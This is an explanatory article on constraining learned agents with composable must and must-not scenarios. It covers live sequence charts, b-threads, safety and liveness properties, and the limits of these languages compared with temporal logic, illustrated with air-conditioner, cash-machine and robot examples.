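# Constraining Learned Agents with Composable Must and Must-Not Scenarios

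## What are must and must-not scenarios?

In software engineering, a scenario is a small, self-contained rule that states what must, may or must not happen after a particular sequence of events. Engineers write many scenarios, usually one per requirement, and a general-purpose program runs them together to produce the system's behavior. The approach dates from the late 1990s, when engineers used it to specify requirements for systems such as telephones and rail cars. Since about 2020, researchers have also used it to constrain agents that learn their behavior by trial and error.

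*BPjs* (Bar-Sinai, Weiss and Shmuel, 2018), a paper on a tool for writing scenarios in JavaScript, gives a small example in which an air conditioner that has turned off must not turn on again within a minute. The paper doesn't give a reason, but it is probably that quick restarts are bad for the compressor. The rule involves three events: TurnACOff, TurnACOn and SecondTick, which a clock produces once a second. An event is a named occurrence, such as a button press, a sensor signal or an action by the machine. A scenario can refer only to things that have names.

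### One story or one object

An air conditioner's controller is a reactive system, which Manna and Pnueli define as a system that keeps up an ongoing interaction with its environment, rather than computing a final value and stopping. Unlike a program that adds up a column of figures, a controller has no final answer to check. How well it works depends on what it does over time, as people press buttons and the room warms up, so its requirements tend to be about order and timing.

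An engineer can describe such behavior in two ways. The first is to take each part of the system separately (the remote control, the thermostat, the compressor) and describe everything it does under all circumstances. This is usually written as a state machine, which lists the states a part can be in and the events that move it from one to another. The second is to follow a single piece of behavior through every part it touches. Damm and Harel (2001), in *LSCs*, describe the first, called intra-object behavior, as "all relevant parts of stories for one object" and the second, called inter-object behavior, as "one story for all relevant objects".

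The one-minute rule takes one sentence to state as a scenario, but an object-by-object description splits it across several objects. The compressor's state machine needs an extra resting state that it leaves after sixty ticks, and the thermostat and the remote control each need a way to handle a compressor that won't start. Someone reading only the thermostat's description would not learn that the rule exists. Anyone changing the minute to two would have to find every part of the rule.

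Object descriptions have a strong advantage, though, because finished software normally consists of code for each object. Damm and Harel regarded converting between scenarios and object descriptions as a central problem in specifying behavior. Scenario-based programming is an attempt to avoid that conversion by running the scenarios directly.

### From sample runs to rules

Engineers were drawing scenarios well before anyone could run them. In a message sequence chart, each object is a vertical line, each message is an arrow from one line to another, and time runs down the page. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, published the first international standard for the notation, *Messages sequence chart (MSC)* (1993), and the ITU (2011) edition is still in force. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) applies the charts to agents that run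 on language models.

These charts don't specify whether they describe all the behaviors of a system or only some samples, an old question that Damm and Harel took up. In practice, engineers mostly used them for samples. Suppose a chart shows a person switching the air conditioner off, waiting two minutes and switching it on again. The chart shows that this run can happen, but it doesn't exclude a restart after ten seconds. A controller capable of every possible sequence of events would fit the chart as well as a good one.

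Damm and Harel's live sequence charts, first circulated in 1998, add the missing distinction by making each chart either existential or universal. An existential chart requires at least one run of the system to meet the chart's starting condition at some point and then follow the chart. A universal chart requires every run to follow the chart each time the starting condition holds. The starting condition can itself be a sequence of events, drawn in a separate box called the prechart. A universal chart is therefore an if-then rule, with the prechart as the "if".

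Elements inside a chart are also either "hot" (mandatory) or "cold" (provisional). A hot message must arrive once an object has sent it, while a cold one may be lost. A false hot condition aborts the run with an error, while a false cold condition only makes the system leave that chart and continue.

Hot conditions can also express prohibitions. In *Specifying and executing behavioral requirements*, Harel and Marelly (2003) build what they call an anti-scenario by putting the unwanted sequence in the prechart and making the body of the chart a single hot condition that is always false. For the air conditioner, the prechart would contain TurnACOff and then TurnACOn with fewer than sixty ticks between them. Any run that completes this sequence violates the requirements.

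Damm and Harel themselves pointed out a weakness of universal charts. If the prechart never occurs, the system satisfies the chart automatically. For example, an air conditioner without an off switch obeys the one-minute rule. They wanted tools to check that at least one run reaches the "then" part.

Before Harel and Marelly's Play-Engine (2003), charts were compared with a system that somebody else had to build. The Play-Engine runs the charts as a program, without a state machine built for each object. In "play-in", the user clicks through a story on a mock-up of the control panel that has no behavior behind it and indicates how the system should respond, and the tool draws the chart. In "play-out", the user operates the same mock-up freely while the engine tracks all the universal charts at once and carries out whatever they require at each moment. Existential charts serve as tests, and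 the engine checks whether they ever complete.

Behavioral programming moved the idea into ordinary code. David Harel, Assaf Marron and Gera Weiss introduced it in 2010 with a library for the language Java, and versions for C, JavaScript and other languages followed. Here a scenario is a short piece of code, a b-thread. *Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes b-threads as standalone, each typically concerned with a single requirement, for behavior that the system should include or avoid. Before every event, each b-thread declares which events it requests, which it waits for and which it blocks, and a selection step then picks one event that some b-thread requests and none blocks. The air-conditioner rule, as Bar-Sinai and colleagues describe it, comes to about four lines:

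```
repeat forever:
    wait for TurnACOff
    repeat 60 times:
        wait for SecondTick, and meanwhile block TurnACOn
```

This b-thread prevents an early restart, which the anti-scenario identifies as a violation only after it happens. The b-thread does not refer to the thermostat, the remote control or any other b-thread, so it blocks TurnACOn during that minute whichever of them requests it.

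That independence is the main attraction. *From Stories to Bugs* (2026), which uses behavioral programming to generate tests for interactive software, illustrates it with a toy example. One scenario requests three presses of a green button, and another requests ten presses of a red one. The thirteen presses can come in 286 different orders. Adding a third scenario that blocks a green press immediately after another green press leaves 165 orders. The third scenario can be added without opening the first two or knowing how they work.

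### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists divide requirements like these into two classes, and a requirement's class determines what anyone can check while the system is running. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines both precisely, treating an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as the set of acceptable sequences.

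A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can correct. The one-minute rule, which forbids the air conditioner from coming back on within a minute of going off, is a safety property. If the air conditioner goes off at noon and comes on twenty seconds later, the rule is broken at that moment, and nothing that happens afterward can undo the violation.

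A liveness property is one that can still be satisfied after any finite sequence of events. For example, suppose an air conditioner must eventually come on whenever somebody asks for cooling. Even after an hour in a hot room, this requirement hasn't been violated, because the machine might still start. If the air conditioner must come on within five minutes, the requirement is a safety property, because missing the deadline violates it permanently. So a "must" requirement can be a liveness property or a safety property, while prohibitions like the one-minute rule are safety properties. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

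Prohibitions alone can't make a system act. An air conditioner that never turns on follows the one-minute rule and any other rule about when it must not start, but it doesn't cool the room. The drive to act comes from b-threads that request events in a behavioral program and from reward in a learned agent.

### Why a learned agent is a harder case

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores its progress on the task. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from observations. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less: G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, for some γ between 0 and 1. Some methods add a second signal, the cost,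 which counts constraint violations, and try to keep its expected total under a limit. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine the agent's behavior.

Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues (2022) observe in *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a learned agent is still a reactive system, since it repeatedly takes an input and reacts to it. Nobody wrote down the agent's behavior, but scenarios can refer to its actions if each action has an event name.

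In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022) trained agents to steer a small wheeled robot to a target without a map. The agent received seven distance readings and the target's direction and distance, and it could move forward, turn left or turn right. The reward was 1 for reaching the target and −1 for a collision. On every other step, it was three times the distance the robot had moved closer to the target, minus 0.001 to discourage extra steps. Agents trained with this reward reached the target without a collision about 95% of the time.

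Even successful agents sometimes turned back and forth on the spot, or made a long series of right turns where a few left turns would have done. Sometimes the robot did not drive toward a target that was straight ahead with a clear path. The reward did little to discourage any of this, because the only penalty for a wasted turn was a thousandth of a point and some delay.

A simple rule would correct the first habit. After turning left, the robot must not turn right until it has moved forward, and the same applies with left and right exchanged. Like the air-conditioner rule, this one has an event that starts a ban and another that lifts it. In a behavioral program, it could be added as one more b-thread. It can't be added that way to the robot's network, which has nine inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units each and three outputs, joined by 1,408 connection weights. None of the inputs even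 records which way the robot last turned. Corsi and colleagues kept the rule outside the network, as a scenario, and used it to generate a cost during training.

Weights can sometimes be edited directly. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Hu, Tang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra inspect and rewrite the weights of a small language model. By changing 1,023 numbers, it raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 8.35% to 37.80%. But two further searches with the same model and test found different edits, which raised the score by 27.30 and 5.00 points, and in six of the study's sixteen attempts the editor kept the original weights. The edits were also meant to improve an average score rather than enforce a rule that holds every time.

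More targeted methods can change a single fact in a language model, so that it says, for example, that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found that two standard methods suppress the old fact without overwriting it. For one method on the model GPT-2 XL, removing the same tenth of the edited layer's weights made the original fact the model's more likely answer again in 82% of new cases. Inserting a way of judging is harder still. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) reports that such editing produced small useful shifts, but often ran into trouble when the expert's judgments were far from the model's own.

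All three studies concern language models, which are far larger than the robot's network, but the same kind of difficulty applies. An engineer can change the weights and measure the effect, but nobody can yet write a rule such as "not within a minute" into them and read it back later. The other option is to retrain the network, which Yerushalmi and colleagues considered infeasible to do every time requirements change. The resources needed matter less for a network as small as the robot's, but each training run produces a new policy, which somebody has to check for odd behaviour all over again.

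People can still read and edit scenarios. They can change the minute in the one-minute rule to two, for example, or delete the rule. The preface to *Come, Let's Play* (Harel and Marelly, 2003), a book on the Play-Engine, called programming by scenarios "a lot closer to how people think about systems", but left open which systems it would suit and how to use it for large ones. Those questions are more pressing for learned agents. The author of a behavioral program writes both the requests and the prohibitions, whereas a learned agent finds its own way to get reward within what the rules allow. The question is whether many independent rules, each about as simple as the one for the air conditioner, can together capture what people want from such an agent.

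## How do independent scenarios combine into one behavior?

Charts and b-threads combine by broadly the same rule. An event happens only if at least one scenario calls for it and no scenario forbids it. Harel and Marelly compared the engine that runs the charts to an over-obedient citizen who acts only when a rule prescribes the action and no other rule forbids it. The two languages differ in how a scenario calls for or forbids an event, and in what happens when one scenario demands something that another forbids.

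### Inside a chart

In *Assert and Negate Revisited*, Harel and Maoz use a cash machine to show how a universal chart works. When the machine asks which service the customer wants and the customer chooses a withdrawal, the machine must ask for the amount. If the customer then enters an amount, the machine must ask the bank to deduct it. If the bank reports that it has done so, the machine must confirm the withdrawal and hand over the money.

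In the original notation, the question about the service and the customer's choice would form the prechart, and the request for an amount would be the main chart. Harel and Maoz drop the separate prechart box and let any cold stretch of a chart serve as a prechart. The cold stretch doesn't have to happen, but once it does, the hot part after it has to follow. One chart can therefore hold several if-then rules in a row, as the cash machine chart does.

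While the system runs, the engine tracks each chart's cut, which is the set of positions that the chart's objects have reached. When the first event of a chart occurs, the engine opens what Harel and Marelly call a live copy of the chart, and each further matching event moves that copy's cut forward. Several copies of one chart can be open at once, each at a different cut.

*Modal Scenarios as Automata* (Harel and Kantor, 2014) divides every event at a given cut into one of three groups. An enabled event may come next in the chart and moves the cut forward. A violating event appears in the chart but is out of order. An indifferent event doesn't appear in the chart and leaves the cut where it is.

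A violating event is more serious when the cut is hot than when it is cold. A cut is hot if at least one object is at a point that it must move beyond. Suppose the cash machine has asked for an amount and the customer walks away. The cut is cold, because nothing obliges the customer to answer. If the machine goes back to asking which service the customer wants, that message is out of order, but the engine closes the old copy and opens a new one. Once the bank has deducted the money, the cut is hot, and going back to the first question breaks the requirements. Doing nothing forever also breaks them, because a hot cut must eventually lead to a cold one. Charts express liveness through hot elements. Printing a receipt along the way doesn't affect the cut, because the chart has no message for it.

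All of this assumes a convention that the drawing doesn't show. Harel and Kantor call it the strict reading and describe two others. Under the tolerant reading, out-of-order messages have no effect, so the machine could go back to its first question and pay out afterward. Under the immediate reading, any event that isn't enabled is a violation, so even the receipt would be illegal between the deduction and the payment.

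The convention matters a lot once there are many charts because, under the strict reading, an author who draws a message to require it also forbids it at every other point where the chart's cut is hot. Damm and Harel let authors extend this ban to messages the chart doesn't show. In their rail-car example, this keeps a car from exchanging arrival messages while it is departing.

### Several charts at once

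Each universal chart allows a certain set of runs. Harel and Maoz define the meaning of several universal charts as the runs that all of them allow:

L = L₁ ∩ L₂ ∩ … ∩ Lₙ

Here Lᵢ is the set of runs that chart i allows. Suppose a second chart forbids the cash machine to hand over money after the bank has answered that the account is blocked. Neither chart covers the other's case, and a machine that satisfies both pays out when the bank agrees and refuses when the account is blocked. Adding a universal chart can only remove runs from the set of runs that all of them allow. Existential charts don't narrow this set, because each needs only one run that follows it, and different charts can be satisfied by different runs.

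The intersection determines which runs are acceptable, but not how to produce one. The Play-Engine produces a run one event at a time. It searches the live copies for an event that some main chart calls for and that wouldn't violate any other chart. It carries out that event, advances every copy in which the event is enabled, and searches again. When it finds no such event, it waits for the user's next action.

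Harel and Marelly acknowledge two gaps in this procedure. The engine avoids causing violations, but it can't stop a user or the environment from doing something out of order. And if one chart requires an event that another forbids, the engine may leave it undone.

### B-threads as small machines

Harel, Marron and Weiss, in *Programming Coordinated Behavior in Java*, kept this mechanism and left out the diagrams. They define a b-thread as a small state machine with two extra labels on each state:

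⟨S, E, →, init, R, B⟩

S is the set of states, the points where the b-thread pauses, and init is its starting state. E is the set of events that concern the b-thread. The arrows, →, give the state each event leads to. R(s) is the set of events the b-thread requests in state s, and B(s) is the set it blocks there.

The one-minute rule for the air conditioner has 61 states in this form. In the first, the b-thread waits for TurnACOff and blocks nothing. In each of the other sixty, it waits for another SecondTick and blocks TurnACOn. It never requests anything, so R(s) is empty in every state. The definition has no separate set for "wait for" because the arrows represent it. A b-thread waits for an event if the event's arrow leads to a new state. If the arrow leads back to the same state, the event changes nothing.

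Now suppose that n b-threads are running and that they are in states s₁ to sₙ. An event e can occur if and only if

e ∈ R₁(s₁) ∪ … ∪ Rₙ(sₙ)  and  e ∉ B₁(s₁) ∪ … ∪ Bₙ(sₙ).

An event e can occur when at least one b-thread requests it and none blocks it. When e occurs, each b-thread it affects takes its transition for e, and the others stay in their current states.

A program puts this into practice by repeating three steps:

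1. Declare. Each b-thread runs its ordinary code until it reaches its next pause, where it makes its three declarations.
2. Select. When every b-thread has paused, the selection step picks one event that satisfies the condition above.
3. Wake. The b-threads that requested the event or were waiting for it resume. The others stay paused, and their declarations still count in the next round.

Since selection has to wait for everyone, a single b-thread that gets stuck in a long calculation holds up the whole program.

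If several b-threads request the same event, it happens once and satisfies all of them. Harel and colleagues illustrate this with a drive from New York to Los Angeles. One b-thread has the route and another has the daily schedule of driving, meals and sleep, and each mile driven counts toward both. This merging is usually what people want, and it lets each b-thread request an event without checking whether another already has.

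One event can satisfy requests from several b-threads, which can also mislead programmers, as another example from Harel and colleagues shows. A robot in a maze can move forward or make a quarter turn clockwise, so a left turn takes three quarter turns. After each move forward, one b-thread requests three turns in order to try the passage on the left. Later, the robot's wheels become uneven and sometimes swing it a quarter turn clockwise at the end of a move. Three more turns would undo the swing, but adding a b-thread that requests them whenever the fault occurs would not fix the problem. The same three turns would satisfy both b-threads, leaving the robot facing straight ahead instead of left. The patch that Harel and colleagues give requests six turns. It leaves the old code unchanged, but whoever writes it has to know what the old code requests.

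### The hot and cold water program

A program for mixing water from two taps is small enough to follow event by event. This version comes from *Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where BPpy is the Python version of behavioral programming. Each HOT or COLD event pours a small amount of water. The program starts with two b-threads:

```
add_hot:
    repeat 3 times:
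        request HOT

add_cold:
    repeat 3 times:
        request COLD
```

Neither of them mentions the other, and nothing sets an order. The program can produce any sequence of three hot and three cold pours, and there are 20 of these, including one that begins with three hot pours in a row. After the system has been running for a while, somebody decides that two hot pours in a row are unsafe. An engineer could rewrite add_hot so that it keeps track of the cold water. Instead, the paper adds a third b-thread:

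```
control:
    repeat forever:
        wait for HOT
        wait for any event, and meanwhile block HOT
```

The table follows one possible run of all three.

| Round | add_hot requests | add_cold requests | control blocks | Allowed | Selected | Who resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HOT (1st) | COLD (1st) | nothing | HOT, COLD | HOT | add_hot, control |
| 2 | HOT (2nd) | COLD (1st) | HOT | COLD | COLD | add_cold, control |
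| 3 | HOT (2nd) | COLD (2nd) | nothing | HOT, COLD | COLD | add_cold |
| 4 | HOT (2nd) | COLD (3rd) | nothing | HOT, COLD | HOT | add_hot, control |
| 5 | HOT (3rd) | COLD (3rd) | HOT | COLD | COLD | add_cold, control |
| 6 | HOT (3rd) | nothing | nothing | HOT | HOT | add_hot, control |

The new rule takes effect in rounds 2 and 5. In both, add_hot requests HOT as it did before control was added, but the request has to wait. In round 3, control doesn't resume, because it is waiting for HOT and the event is COLD.

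Four of the 20 orders remain: the two that alternate hot and cold, and the two that begin and end with hot and include two cold pours in a row. The code of add_hot and add_cold is unchanged, and deleting control would bring back all 20 orders. Like the one-minute rule, control also blocks the event when any other b-thread requests it, which a condition inside add_hot would not do.

The run in the table depends on a lucky choice in round 4. COLD was also allowed there, and picking it would have used up the cold water and left the last hot pour permanently blocked.

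### Choosing among allowed events

In rounds 1, 3 and 4, two events satisfy the condition, and the definition doesn't determine which should happen. Harel, Marron and Weiss consider this useful because designers can write the scenarios first and decide separately how to choose between events.

The simplest policy is to take whichever allowed event comes up first. The original Play-Engine does this, which can cause a violation that a different order would have avoided. In *Smart Play-Out of Behavioral Requirements*, Harel, Kugler and colleagues therefore had the engine look ahead for a sequence that completes every active chart. Another policy is to choose at random. BPpy's standard random selection gives each allowed event the same chance, but programmers can write other odds into a b-thread, such as a coin that lands heads 40% of the time.

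For testing, the variety of possible orders is an advantage. *From Stories to Bugs* applied behavioral programming to Magento, a platform for online shops, which had an intermittent fault in the shipping fee. Ordinary replays reproduced the fault 3.6% of the time. Favoring orders in which different users' actions overlapped raised the rate to 41.2%. The scenarios allowed all of these orders, so a fault that matters to customers can depend entirely on choices the scenarios leave open.

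A program that has to behave predictably needs a fixed policy, and the Java library uses priorities. Each b-thread has a number, and lower numbers go first. Each b-thread also lists its own requests in order of preference. Harel, Marron and Weiss demonstrate this with a tic-tac-toe program that plays O. One b-thread requests all nine squares at every turn, first the center, then the corners, then the edges. It doesn't check which squares are free, because other b-threads block the used ones. With only this b-thread and the rules of the game, the program can play legally, though it will probably lose. B-threads added later, with higher priority, complete a line of two O's or stop a line of two X's, and winning ranks above defending.

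Priorities take away some of the independence that makes scenarios attractive. The b-thread that declares a draw counts nine moves without checking the board. If the ninth move wins the game, the program declares the right result only because the b-threads that detect wins have higher priority. Reading the draw b-thread alone is therefore not enough to tell that it is correct. Priorities are easy to manage with a handful of tactics, but in a large program every new b-thread must be ranked against all the others.

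Learning can replace the ranking. *Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning* tries this on a pancake mixer, which adds equal numbers of dry and wet portions in any order. One b-thread requests blueberries. To keep the berries from bursting, two others block them until three quarters of the mixture is in and the batter is thin enough. If the program alternates dry and wet portions, starting with a dry one, the batter never gets thinner than it was at the start, so the blueberries stay blocked to the end even though the program has obeyed every block.

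The researchers attached rewards to the blueberry b-thread instead of prescribing an order: a small penalty while its request is waiting and a reward of 1 once the berries are in. They trained a neural network to choose among the allowed events. The network found a correct run in 15 to 20 seconds, while an exhaustive search took 123 to 927 seconds, depending on the number of portions and the permitted range of thickness. The network used more than ten times as much memory. Training stopped as soon as the network produced one correct sequence, so the comparison measures how fast each method finds a single correct run, not how reliably the network would choose if the ingredients arrived in an unexpected order.

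### Why "must not" is stronger than "must"

Under all of these policies, selection considers only events that no b-thread blocks. If ten b-threads request an event and one blocks it, the event doesn't happen, even if the ten have higher priority. In another of the Java examples, a b-thread that prints "Good Morning!" ten times has priority over one that prints "Good Evening!" ten times, so all the morning greetings print first. When a third b-thread blocks each greeting in turn, the greetings alternate, even though the third b-thread has the lowest priority.

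In a behavioral program, then, "must not" is absolute, but "must" is only a proposal. A blocked request doesn't cause an error. It waits until the block ends, which may be never, as with the blueberries. Charts are defined differently. A chart doesn't allow a run in which a hot message never happens, so anyone who checks such a run can call it a violation. When the Play-Engine runs the charts, however, a prohibition in one chart still delays a demand in another. Researchers later added a "must finish" declaration to behavioral programming so that authors could state such obligations.

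Because of this asymmetry, anyone who adds a b-thread to an existing program can be sure that the older b-threads still prevent everything they prevented before. A b-thread that only blocks can remove behavior but never create it, and nothing added later can cancel its block. However, the new b-thread may leave any request waiting forever, and the only way to find out is to examine the whole program.

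Even an absolute block applies only to events that the program selects. The one-minute rule stops every b-thread from turning on the air conditioner too early, but it does not stop a technician from connecting the compressor directly to the power supply.

Absolute blocks can also be too strict, since many everyday prohibitions have exceptions. *On Integrating Large Language Models and Scenario-Based Programming for Improving Software Reliability* (2025) extends BPpy with "soft" blocks, each with a priority that a higher-priority request can override. In a game where players place discs in slots, the program normally avoids the slots beneath a position where a fork could form, but a higher-priority request to play there can still go through. Ordinary "hard" blocks remain available. The effect of a soft block depends on the rest of the program, so to know whether a move is off limits, a reader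 has to check the priority of every request that might override the block.

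## What can scenarios express, and what can they not?

Soft blocks are one of several extensions that let scenarios express more. Researchers determine exactly what a scenario language can express by translating it into temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about what happens over time. Logicians understand well what these languages can express, so a translation shows how scenarios compare with them.

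### Charts as formulas

Temporal logic adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not". Gp means p always holds, Fp means p holds now or at some later point, and Xp means p holds at the next step. The formula p U q means q eventually happens and p holds at every step until then. In linear temporal logic, or LTL, a formula describes a single run. Branching logics also cover the choices open to a system at each moment, with A for "on every run from here" and E for "on at least one run from here". CTL, a simple branching logic, requires an A or an E directly in front of each temporal operator. CTL* allows these operators to be combined freely, so it contains both LTL and CTL.

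Kugler, Harel and colleagues (2005), in *Temporal Logic for Scenario-Based Specifications*, translated a kernel of the live sequence chart language, without variables, into CTL*. One of their charts is about a mobile phone with a cover. Whenever the user opens the cover, the speaker must turn silent. The prechart holds one message, Open, and the main chart holds another, Silent. The translation is:

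AG(Open → X(N U Silent)), where N = ¬Open ∧ ¬Silent

On every run, whenever the user opens the cover, neither message may occur from the next step until the speaker turns silent. The U also requires the speaker to turn silent eventually, so this small chart contains a liveness requirement. N comes from the strict reading of charts, which forbids a chart's messages at the wrong moment. This has the odd side effect that a user who opens the cover, closes it and opens it again before the speaker has reacted breaks the requirement. Kugler and colleagues' "tolerant" label removes this side effect and leaves the simpler G(Open → F Silent).

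A main chart with several messages gives a nested formula, N U (m₁ ∧ X(N U (m₂ ∧ …))). An existential chart uses the same nesting with EF in front, so at least one run must contain the sequence somewhere. In the paper's example, a user dials 911, opens the antenna and gets an answer.

Kugler and colleagues proved that existential charts can be expressed in CTL, and universal charts in both LTL and CTL. An engineer can therefore write a universal chart as a statement about single runs in LTL, or put an A in front of every temporal operator to get a CTL formula with the same meaning. They also drew charts for several common formulas: p happens eventually, p always holds, p happens infinitely often, and every p leads to a later q.

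The formulas can get very long because the basic translation lists every order in which a chart's messages may arrive. When the user closes the phone's cover, two messages quiet the speaker and two others update the display. The order within each pair is fixed, but the pairs are independent, so the four messages can arrive in six orders. Two independent sequences of ten messages would allow 184,756 orders. Klose, Toben and colleagues report that even charts of moderate size produce prohibitively large formulas. Kugler and colleagues found a much shorter translation that compares messages two at a time, but it works only if no message appears twice in the same chart.

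### Requirements that charts cannot express

Kernel charts can be translated into CTL*, but some CTL* formulas have no equivalent set of kernel charts. In their survey *Some Results on the Expressive Power and Complexity of LSCs*, Harel, Maoz and Segall attribute one gap to each chart having a single quantifier. A chart applies either to every run or to at least one run, and it can't nest one quantifier inside the other.

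The formula AG EF Off nests an existential path quantifier inside a universal one. It means that, whatever has happened so far, it is still possible to switch the machine off. A universal chart that required Off would force somebody to switch the machine off. A single run containing Off would satisfy an existential chart, even if the machine could also get stuck in a state where the switch no longer works. Any requirement to keep an option open has the same form as AG EF Off, including a rule that a robot must never drive into a corner it can't get out of. Damm and Harel thought that charts could be extended to cover some such formulas, but judged this too complex and unnecessary for real use. That may be right for telephones and rail cars, but "it must always remain possible to stop it" is one of the first requirements many people would think of for a learned agent.

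Even without nesting, universal charts can't express some properties. One is F(a ∧ Xa), which requires a to happen twice in a row at some point in the run. *Relating Inter-Agent and Intra-Agent Specifications* (Bontemps, 2005) proves that no set of universal charts is equivalent to this formula. An equivalent set would need a chart that forbids at least one run, because the formula forbids some runs. A universal chart applies every time its prechart occurs, regardless of what came earlier, so adding events to the front of a forbidden run can't make it acceptable. The chart would therefore also forbid the same run with two a's added to the front, which the formula allows.

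The same argument would rule out "a happens at least once", but Kugler and colleagues can draw it using a label, Initial, that makes a chart apply only at the start of a run. The exact limits therefore depend on the version of the language. Damm, Toben and Westphal (2007), in *On the Expressive Power of Live Sequence Charts*, describe two dialects that grew out of the original proposal, one for play-in and play-out and one for formal, model-based development. They showed that every chart has an equivalent CTL* formula, but some CTL* formulas have no equivalent chart. They also showed that "bonded" charts, in which conditions appear only together with messages, have exactly the same expressive power as a fragment of CTL*, by translating that fragment back into charts.

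Harel and colleagues compare this translation with the one by Kugler and colleagues. The later one handles variables but not precharts in general, and the earlier one handles precharts but not variables. The two agree on charts that contain only messages, and neither handles explicit time. The one-minute rule for the air conditioner therefore treats each tick of a clock as an event.

A chart can require a message to occur an even number of times before a loop ends, by placing the message twice inside the loop and leaving the number of rounds open. LTL cannot express this, so once loops are allowed, each language can express properties that the other cannot.

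Bontemps calls the charts "highly succinct, but inexpressive" and considers their inexpressiveness an advantage, because logics such as LTL are probably too expressive for real-world use. His evidence is a case study and the fact that some automatic analyses are computationally easier for charts than for LTL. But checking a system that interacts with an environment, as an agent does, is as hard for charts as for LTL.

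### Obligations in a behavioral program

B-threads are ordinary code with memory, so a b-thread can follow a run from its first event and record whether event a has happened twice in a row. The argument about charts therefore doesn't apply to b-threads. However, request, wait for and block can't express liveness.

Yaacov, Elyasaf and Weiss (2024), in *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive*, give the example of a railway crossing with three lines. Passenger trains may approach at any time, and freight trains must approach at least three times. One b-thread requests passenger trains forever, and another requests a freight train three times. Nothing blocks the freight trains, but the selection step can pick a passenger train every time, in which case no freight train ever comes.

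This run breaks no rule of behavioral programming, since some b-thread requested each event and none blocked it. The run also doesn't go wrong at any particular moment, because a freight train could always come next. The selection step checks one event at a time, so if it allows every finite beginning of a run, it allows the whole infinite run. The runs of such a program therefore form a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, but the requirement "at least three freight trains" is not a safety property.

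A programmer can try to get the same effect with blocks. At the crossing, a later requirement is that a maintenance train must approach between any two freight trains. The program requests only three maintenance trains, and if all of them come before the first freight train, the second freight train waits forever. One repair by Yaacov and colleagues adds a b-thread that makes each kind of train approach exactly once in each of the first three rounds. The program then meets every requirement, but it also forbids two passenger trains before the first freight train, which no requirement ruled out. Such over-specification can cause trouble later if a new requirement rules out the remaining behavior.

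Their better solution is the must-finish label, which a b-thread can attach to any point where it pauses:

```
repeat 3 times:
    request FreightApproaching, must finish
```

Formally, each b-thread i gets a function Lᵢ that assigns 1 to its must-finish states and 0 to the others. The b-thread above has four states: three labeled 1, in which it is still waiting for a freight train, and a last one labeled 0. A run is live if

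for every b-thread i and every time t, there is a later time t′ with Lᵢ(sᵢ(t′)) = 0,

where sᵢ(t′) is the state of b-thread i at time t′. In other words, no b-thread gets stuck in must-finish states forever.

The definition treats each b-thread separately, so the b-threads don't all have to be out of their must-finish states at the same time. Yaacov and colleagues show the difference with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto targets. In one version, each box has its own b-thread, which is in a must-finish state while the box is off target. Each box must then keep returning to a target, but the boxes can do so at different times. In the other version, a single b-thread stays in a must-finish state until all the boxes are on targets together. Both are reasonable ways to formalize "the boxes belong on the targets", so whoever writes the scenarios has to notice the difference.

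The must-finish label rules out endless delay but allows any finite delay. A run is still live if a million passenger trains pass before the third freight train does. The label also doesn't help the selection step make good choices, so that requires a separate search or learning algorithm.

To test how much the extended language can express, the researchers used 55 requirement patterns common in industrial specifications, which Dwyer and colleagues collected in 1999. The older declarations were enough for 37 of them. The other 18 involve liveness, and must-finish let the researchers write all of these as small b-threads.

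One of the liveness patterns is "s responds to p, after q until r". For an air conditioner, it could mean that between switching the power on and switching it off, every request for cooling must lead to the compressor starting. The b-thread for this pattern waits for a request and then blocks the power-off event until the compressor starts. This implements the pattern correctly, because the response must come before r. But it also means that somebody who asks for cooling and then changes their mind can't switch the machine off until the compressor has started, which might well surprise an engineer who picked the pattern by its name.

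Yaacov and colleagues checked each b-thread by running it alongside another that constantly requests every event. A model checker, a program that examines all possible runs, confirmed that every run that keeps leaving the b-thread's must-finish states satisfies the pattern. This check would catch a b-thread that allows a bad run, but not one that forbids good runs as well as bad ones. The result is strong evidence that b-threads can cover the requirements engineers usually write, but it doesn't show whether people want the same kinds of things from learned agents.

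### Why "eventually always" needs a guess

The pattern "eventually always p" needs an extra device. For example, a heating system may overshoot at first, but from some point on the temperature must stay in range forever.

The problem arises because a b-thread's state depends only on the events so far. Suppose a b-thread's labels made exactly the acceptable runs live. A run in which the temperature stays in range from the start is acceptable, so the b-thread must at some point reach a state labeled 0. If the temperature then leaves the range once and stays inside it afterwards, the run is still acceptable, so the b-thread must reach a state labeled 0 again. Repeating this step forever gives a run in which the temperature keeps leaving the range while the b-thread keeps reaching states labeled 0. By the definition, this run is live even though the heating never settles.

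The solution is to let the b-thread guess when to start enforcing p, rather than recognize when things have settled. Each event carries an additional value that no b-thread constrains, and the b-thread uses this value as a coin toss. It starts in a loop marked must-finish, so some toss has to end the loop eventually. From then on, it blocks every event in which p is false. This works only if the program controls p, because a b-thread can't block something outside the program's control, such as a cold night.

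### How short the programs are

Two languages can express the same requirement at very different lengths. In *On the Succinctness of Idioms for Concurrent Programming*, Harel, Katz and colleagues (2015) measured a program's length by counting the states and transitions of all its b-threads. They found that removing any one of requesting, waiting and blocking from the language made some programs exponentially longer.

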